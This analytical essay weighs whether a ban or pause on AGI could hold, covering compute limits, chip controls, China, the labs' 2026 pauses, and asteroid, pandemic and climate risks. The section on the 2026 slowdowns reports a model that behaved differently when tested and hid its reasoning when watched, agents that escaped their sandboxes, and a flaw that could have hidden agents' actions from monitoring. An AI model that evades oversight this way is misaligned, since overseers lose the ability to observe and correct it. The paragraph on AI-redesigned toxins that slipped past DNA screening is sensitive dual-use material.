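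The small number of companies able to build AGI makes restraint easier. Suppose each capable actor has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of secretly building AGI despite a ban. With three such actors, the chance that the ban survives ten years is about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰). With ten, it is about 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). Better inspections would improve both figures, but cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms would add actors. A ban would therefore be most likely to hold if governments agreed on it while only a few companies could build AGI.

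## The industry observed: who can build AGI, and what happened when labs slowed

Only a few companies can currently build frontier models. *On Inevitability* counts two, both in the same city, and questions whether something so centralised could be inevitable. The few people able to push the frontier keep moving between the same firms, which adopt the same methods at about the same time. Borretti contrasts the AI race, which includes only the United States and China, with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and even North Korea built.

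More than two companies are contenders to build AGI. According to Freedom Bunker, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October 2026 and says the latest, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train large models. The number matters because a ban is more likely to hold when fewer actors could break it.

### What a frontier lab needs

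The most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them and Google designs its own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of both. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that the chips need. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Borretti's claim that Europe is irrelevant to AI is true of its labs but not of ASML. A few governments acting together could cut off the supply of new chips, but they could not recall the millions already in use.

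China is trying to escape this dependence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The bottleneck may therefore last only a few more years.

High costs also keep the number of builders small. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend well over $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and their cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Companies can still raise the money if investors believe in them. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic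 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Data centres also need permission from local and state governments, which is becoming harder to get. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Pennsylvania now requires binding commitments on matters such as energy affordability, and developers must win local approval before the state will review their permits. Ordinary planning law can therefore delay even the richest companies, although nobody designed these rules to prevent AGI and a company can build elsewhere.

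OpenAI once thought that governments could use these bottlenecks. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international agency to inspect the largest projects, and argued that tracking computing power and energy use gave some hope of making this work. It also warned that every year superintelligence would get cheaper to build and more actors would be able to build it. So far the cost of building a frontier model has risen, because the best models keep improving. But the cost of matching any given model has fallen fast, which is the main weakness of a limit on computing power.

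### How quickly a limit on computing power erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, but estimates of how fast this happens vary. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year.

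Suppose governments forbid training runs that use more than a fixed amount of computing power, and AGI would at first need *R* times that amount. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, AGI becomes possible within the limit after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | If AGI needs 10 times the limit | If AGI needs 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
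| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 9 times | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

The last row shows what would happen if AI researchers doubled the pace of a threefold gain, making it ninefold, which is no longer far-fetched. WPXI reports that the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Because METR measured capability rather than training efficiency, its estimate doesn't establish a ninefold gain.

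Rodriguez compares a compute ceiling to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. As efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Before long, the limit would forbid training runs that are now routine.

But even a fixed limit on computing power would slow the labs down. Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024. Growth of 4.5 times a year, combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, multiplies effective computing power by 13.5 a year. With hardware frozen, efficiency gains alone would multiply it by three. If every doubling counts as an equal step, progress would then continue at about 42 per cent of its former speed.

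The limit might also slow the efficiency gains, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far less. If they are right, the table understates the effect of a limit. But a limit on training would not stop a lab from using more computing power to let a finished model reason for longer.

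### Copied models and smuggled chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so a government cannot recall one after its release. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in 2025 that the average lag had fallen to three months. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. Benchmarks can understate the lag, because developers who are behind can tune their models to well-known tests, but a lag of a year or less gives regulators little time to react to a dangerous new capability.

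Chinese labs may also depend on American ones. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, such as Claude. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, a pause by leading American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have no better model to copy. The American lead would then shrink by less than the length of the pause.

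Smuggling weakens limits on chip exports to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, that many chips would fill a data centre of about 200 megawatts, a fifth the size of the largest today. One lab with all of them could train a strong model, but the chips are divided among many buyers.

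Export controls depend on political decisions as much as on customs enforcement, because governments can also choose to let chips through. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules allowed. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

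### Is China racing to AGI?

The argument that an American pause would hand AGI to China assumes that China is trying to build it. A government that only wants domestically made chips and profitable AI companies isn't racing to AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the public evidence does not show China's leaders racing towards AGI or superintelligence. He thinks the claim that they are racing is dangerous because Americans who believe it may start the race they fear.

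China's published policy mostly supports him. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets that a country could meet without AGI: AI agents and smart devices should reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Spending is also consistent with his view. In 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing, about $18 billion a year, while each of the four big American companies planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026. But Chinese companies can't easily buy the best chips, so their low spending may reflect a shortage of chips as well as limited ambition.

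The companies have declared larger aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The city of Beijing adopted measures in 2023 to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A secret state project is also possible, since the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme secret, but an AGI project would need chips that China is short of.

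There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but much less that the Chinese state is racing to do so. This distinction matters for a treaty because the Chinese government could probably halt its country's AI labs more easily than the US government could halt American ones. It has stopped powerful companies before. It blocked the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020 and banned most for-profit school tutoring the next year.

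Borretti expects China to cooperate because its leaders can understand as well as anyone why a catastrophe would be bad for them. This argument works only if they believe in the danger. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, which is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. But a Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder others, so part of the worry is about America.

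### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US government says openly that it is racing. Its AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In June, Seth (2026) reported the Treasury secretary's view in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, Bessent added that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". Castillo and Chan quote Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later, Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

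The same government has been negotiating with China about AI since May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said then that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. In his view, the American lead makes cooperation possible, and slowing down would put it at risk.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the agenda was to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and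 of keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the warning channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he also called AI almost entirely positive but urged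 great care with its dangers.

None of this limits how fast either country builds AI. Testing methods and a warning channel are useful even to rivals that plan to keep racing, and an agreement about military decisions does not restrict training. Neither government has publicly offered the other's inspectors access to its data centres, which would be much stronger evidence that it wants mutual restraint. But the talks show that the two sides can negotiate about AI while they argue over chips and tariffs. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents expect to meet again in December.

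Chip controls make a wider agreement harder. In a September essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation in slowing AI and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times read the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, and a foreign ministry spokesman called its warnings fearmongering, according to KPBS. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place, so a treaty might have to offer China access to chips in exchange for inspections.

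### The slowdowns of 2026

While governments talked, two American labs slowed parts of their work without any law requiring it.

| Lab | What it slowed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its largest training run | A few weeks | A new model's skill at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
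| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Results of internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI used the August pause to tighten security and run more tests on Astra, the model that had proved very good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe. Nothing obliged OpenAI to wait for evidence that it was, and the company released it anyway.

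The September pause led to repairs. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

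Anthropic's delay is harder for outsiders to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and listed the delay as a business risk. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He objects that Anthropic kept its products on schedule, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before its listing. Besides delaying training, however, the company has held back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better.

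Google did not visibly slow down. Its four Gemini 4 models came out between mid-October and 18 November, after OpenAI's September pause and partly while Anthropic was waiting. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Chinese developers made no comparable public pause either.

OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it can't tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses this cost to argue for common rules, though the company has not put a figure on it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day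 because a major index was adding it. The rise shows that a six-week delay need not scare investors away, but it doesn't prove that they like restraint.

The six-week delay equals half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese labs. If every American lab had waited six weeks, the country would still have been roughly four and a half to ten and a half months ahead, even if Chinese labs had lost no time. Competition between American companies is therefore the main obstacle to short delays, and American law could remove it without China's agreement. This reasoning does not extend to a pause of several years, which would be longer than the lead over Chinese labs.

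### From voluntary pauses to a binding rule

These events show that a frontier lab can stop training for days or weeks and survive. They also suggest that when one lab voluntarily holds back, others do not reliably follow, at least within a few months. But they are a poor experiment, since the labs chose when to stop, often because something had gone wrong. Google had probably trained its autumn models long before they came out, so their release does not show that Google took advantage of its rivals' pauses, or that it would have refused to pause too.

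A binding rule would change the incentives, because no company would lose ground to its rivals by obeying it. Labs' willingness to pause alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a pause they would accept if it applied to everyone. A law would also protect them from accusations of illegally agreeing to hold back products, and inspectors could check training records to determine when a run began.

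The 2026 pauses also cannot show that a law would work. The labs stopped by choice and had no rule to evade, so the pauses didn't test how well inspectors would catch cheating or how long politicians would resist lobbying. Regulators would also need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that this is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates it on internal code that outsiders cannot inspect, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A government would need its own tests, kept secret so that labs could not train for them.

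### Does building early prevent a sudden jump?

OpenAI gave another reason not to wait in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It argued that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". If researchers waited while chips accumulated, the first lab to find the right method could immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware, and capabilities would jump before anyone had time to adapt. Labs that built AI early would be short of hardware and would have to advance in smaller steps.

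Much of this hardware exists because AI succeeded, whereas the argument assumes it would have accumulated anyway. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year ending January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to $115 billion two years later. OpenAI added to the demand in January 2025 by announcing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. If AI had developed more slowly, there would probably be far fewer AI chips by now.

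OpenAI could reply that labs put chips to work as soon as they arrive, so little of the new hardware sits idle until a breakthrough. That is mostly true, and the public has seen a series of models instead of one sudden leap. But if AI learns to do all the work of AI research, a lab could run thousands of copies at once, as Rodriguez describes, in data centres it already has. The larger the stock of chips at that point, the faster capabilities could jump. Early development helped create that stock, so it may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

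The argument is stronger against a long ban on training that lets data-centre construction continue. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and efficiency triples. After a three-year ban, the first training run could have 8 × 27, or 216, times as much effective computing power as the last run before it. Governments could avoid this jump by limiting new data centres as well, or by raising the training limit in small steps when the ban ends. In 2023 OpenAI proposed something similar, a cap on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year. The pauses of 2026 were too short for this to matter, because at the same rate of growth the stock of computing power rises by about 2 per cent in 11 days and 8 per cent in six weeks.

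## Risk estimates: do asteroids, pandemics or climate change require AGI?

People who argue that humanity needs AGI often point to asteroids, pandemics and climate change. Each of these supports their argument only if the danger is serious, existing defences are inadequate, and what those defences lack is intelligence rather than money, factories or political agreement.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of such dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). Each is his own judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, a category in which he includes permanent tyranny.

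| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Other man-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

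Ord wrote that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls even that range surprisingly precise and suggests that the order of magnitude is uncertain too. It makes a partial exception for asteroids, for which astronomers have real data and well-tested models.

### What humanity's survival shows

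People have always lived with natural dangers, so humanity's survival limits how large those dangers can be. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord said that natural risk could not be as high as 1 per cent a century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving so long would be about two in a billion.

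Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worked this out more carefully in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. If we count from the first members of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, this second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The real risk could be far smaller than these limits.

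Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. If a species needs 200,000 years to invent science, its scientists will always see a long record of survival, however dangerous that period was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this effect with several models of how long science takes to appear. In the simplest model, where science can appear early by luck, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly. The bias becomes severe only if science always takes about the same long time to appear. The researchers think this is unlikely, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

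The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Earlier humans did not face nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or man-made climate change, so their survival is not evidence about those risks.

### Asteroids

An asteroid at least 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres across about once in 6 million, according to figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. Smaller asteroids, from about 140 metres across, could devastate a region but not the world. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated 5 million near-Earth objects, of which three hit the Earth. This implies that an object larger than 140 metres strikes about every 11,000 years. The estimate is rough because there were so few hits, and a fourth would have changed it to about 8,300 years.

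These are long-run averages. The risk for the coming century is lower, because astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids and none of those is due to hit. In 1998 they knew of about 200 larger than a kilometre, about 20 per cent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). Congress then ordered NASA to search for the rest. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 and estimates that 50 remain, so the search is about 95 per cent complete. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives a figure of 88 per cent. Such estimates differ because astronomers must infer how many asteroids they have missed, and usually judge size from brightness.

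Ord's figure is consistent with these numbers. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years, which is a 1 in 150,000 chance per century. If astronomers have ruled out 95 per cent of that risk, the remaining risk is about 1 in 3 million. Ord's 1 in 1 million also includes comets, which are harder to find in advance.

The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. Astronomers have found between 38 and 47 per cent of those over 140 metres, depending on the estimate. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts the share at about 10 per cent for asteroids between 45 and 140 metres, which could wreck a city. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* found that the known asteroids are a fair sample of the whole population, so the undiscovered ones probably follow similar orbits and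 telescopes should be able to find them.

Finding an asteroid helps only if someone can deflect it. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one, Didymos. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) reports that the crash shortened its nearly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one. According to NASA, the debris flying off Dimorphos pushed it about as hard as the spacecraft did.

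*Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports that the change in speed was only about 2.7 millimetres per second. A similar mission against a real threat would therefore need plenty of warning. As a rule of thumb, a small change in an asteroid's speed shifts its position along its orbit by three times that change multiplied by the time that passes. An asteroid like Dimorphos would shift by about 2,500 kilometres in ten years and by the Earth's radius in about 25 years. A push ten times as strong would shift it by the Earth's radius in two and a half years.

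Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the European probe Hera has reached Dimorphos and photographed DART's crater. Researchers will spend six months measuring the asteroid's mass and other properties to predict how other asteroids would respond to a similar impact. But nobody has a deflection spacecraft ready to launch. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, told a scientific meeting in February 2026 that the agency had located only about 40 per cent of the 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres, according to The Washington Times (2026).

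Space agencies already know how to find the remaining asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that NASA would need another 30 years at the present rate. NASA's infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, should reach the target within ten years of its launch, which NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) expects no earlier than September 2027. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will search at the same time. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulated the observatory's ten-year survey and found that it would detect 72 per cent of asteroids over 140 metres.

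A lack of money has held this work back more than a lack of ideas. In 2022 NASA delayed NEO Surveyor by two years to save money for other missions. Software also helps, but it doesn't have to be AGI. In 2023 an algorithm written for the Rubin Observatory found a potentially hazardous asteroid, about 180 metres across, that astronomers had missed in another telescope's images. The hardest case is a large comet from the outer solar system, which we might detect only a year or two before impact. An AGI could very quickly plan a mission to intercept it, but the rocket and spacecraft would have to exist already, and governments could build those now.

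### Risks that build up and risks taken once

Asteroid risk accumulates, because every year without a complete defence adds another small chance of disaster. Much of the risk of AGI comes at one moment, when people first build a system they may be unable to control. Nick Bostrom calls the first kind a "state" risk and the second a "step" risk. Waiting longer increases exposure to a state risk, but it doesn't by itself increase a step risk.

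This gives the necessity claim a test. If a danger has probability *r* in each century, the chance that it strikes within *n* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. It equals a one-off risk *q* when *n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *r*). With Ord's estimates, humanity would have to wait this long for each danger to equal a one-off risk from AGI:

| Danger | To equal a 1% risk from AGI | To equal a 10% risk from AGI |
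|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 million years | 10.5 million years |
| All natural dangers | 10,000 years | 105,000 years |
| Natural pandemics | 10,000 years | 105,000 years |
| Climate change | 1,000 years | 10,500 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 30 years | 310 years |

Someone who puts the risk from AGI at 1 per cent cannot justify hurrying to build it because of asteroids. Even if Ord's estimate of the asteroid risk is 100 times too low, that risk would take 10,000 years to add up to 1 per cent, and telescopes and deflection missions will have cut it long before then. The same holds for all natural risks combined, which would take about 140 years to reach 1 per cent even at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year.

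The table assumes that AGI would remove each danger completely, which favours the case for AGI. But it doesn't show whether delay would make AGI safer. A delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AGI by more than the risk it adds from other dangers. Suppose that ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AGI from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 1,000. The asteroid risk over ten years is 1 in 10 million, so the delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added. The risk from engineered pandemics over ten years is about 0.34 per cent, so if AGI would have ended that risk at once, the same delay would do more harm than good. It would be worthwhile again if the research halved the risk from AGI to 0.5 per cent.

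This comparison covers only existential catastrophes. People also die every year of diseases that AGI might cure, and Bostrom's own timing model includes those deaths as a harm of delay.

### Pandemics

Natural pandemics are unlikely to end humanity, but they can kill millions of people. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used data from four centuries of epidemics to estimate that the chance of a pandemic on that scale is about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is about 18 per cent.

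Humanity's long survival is some evidence that natural disease is unlikely to cause extinction, though it is weaker evidence than for asteroids because modern travel spreads disease faster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, and perhaps 870, for natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Medicine and sanitation have also improved, which would tend to lower the risk.

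Most of the time needed to get Moderna's Covid vaccine into use came after it was designed. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, more than 11 months later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing it from the genome | 2 |
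| Making the first doses and injecting the first volunteer | 63 |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 133 |
| The large trial, up to its first result | 112 |
| Further data and the regulators' decision | 32 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so a machine that could do it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. The large trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught Covid. The first result came after 95 cases, 90 of them in people who had received a placebo. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

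A defender of AGI could reply that design took two days only because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Without comparable knowledge of HIV, scientists still have no vaccine after more than 40 years of work. Better science could matter a great deal before an outbreak, and AGI might also predict side effects well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials. This is a good argument that AI would help, but it doesn't establish that only AGI could. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat by preparing prototypes for each family of viruses and having factories and trial sites ready in advance. Governments could fund more of this now. They could also stockpile good masks and clean the air in public buildings,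 which would help against a virus nobody had studied.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times the risk from natural ones. An attacker could try to combine the worst features of several viruses, whereas evolution doesn't select viruses to kill as many people as possible. Of the three examples, engineered pandemics best support the claim that AGI is necessary, because the danger is large and new attacks may require new defences quickly.

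AI also helps attackers, though. Defenders have to test a vaccine for safety, manufacture it in bulk and persuade people to take it, while attackers face none of these obstacles. Advice from an AI may therefore remove a larger share of the attackers' difficulties than of the defenders', unless a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is what stops attackers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined that question in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (nearly 7 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better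 on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the results for all the tasks were pooled, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within weeks, but so few people in either group finished that it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The models are also now more than a year old, and the trial tested beginners, who have less to gain from expert advice than trained people who already have the manual skill. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model still fell short of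 its threshold for helping people develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but developers have little reason to exaggerate such a danger to regulators.

AI can strengthen defences against the same attackers. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the checking software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers to repair it, and it then caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. Narrow tools created this problem and largely fixed it. But the repair doesn't help if a company doesn't check its orders, and most countries don't legally require companies to do so.

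How long humanity can reasonably wait for AGI therefore depends partly on how much AI itself adds to the risk of engineered pandemics. The 30-year figure in the table assumes that this risk is fixed and that AGI would remove it. To the extent that better AI enables attackers to engineer pandemics, holding back AI also lowers the risk. If the danger comes mainly from cheaper DNA and laboratory equipment instead, it will grow with or without AI, and the case for strong AI defences is better.

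### Climate change

At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt said he would rather bet on AI solving climate change than constrain AI and still have the problem. His argument assumes that people will fail to cut emissions with the means they have, and that AI will succeed.

Ord's 1 in 1,000 is for an existential catastrophe, but the main reason to worry about climate change is that far smaller amounts of warming cause heatwaves, floods and failed harvests. The means to limit warming are mostly available. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, estimated that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut the world's emissions by 2030 to half their 2019 level or lower. More than half of that reduction would cost less than $20 a tonne. Keeping warming to about 2°C would leave the world economy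 1.3 to 2.7 per cent smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise be, not counting the damage avoided. The economy would still at least double in size by then.

Emissions rose instead, to a record in 2024. *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, an opinion piece by Hansson in Physics World, concludes that there is "definitely no need for AI", because the solutions have been known for decades and short-term profiteering blocks them. In *Don’t Wait for AI to “Fix” the Climate Crisis*, Heiman (2026) is more favourable to AI but thinks the usual bottleneck is putting existing solutions into use. Even if someone suddenly had the recipe for a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor, she argues, it would still take decades to train people and to build, connect and run the plants.

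Hansson goes too far, since some technical obstacles are real. Emissions from steel, cement, aviation and livestock are hard to cut at a price most buyers would pay. In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that almost half the cuts needed to reach net zero carbon emissions from energy in 2050 would have to come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. In 2023 it lowered its estimate to about 35 per cent, largely because batteries and other technologies had reached the market. Much technology still has to be developed, but the share fell quickly without AGI.

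Other obstacles are political, and a superhuman engineer would not directly remove them. In 2023, the IEA counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects waiting for a grid connection. Governments subsidise fossil fuels, and poor countries pay much higher interest to finance solar farms than rich countries do.

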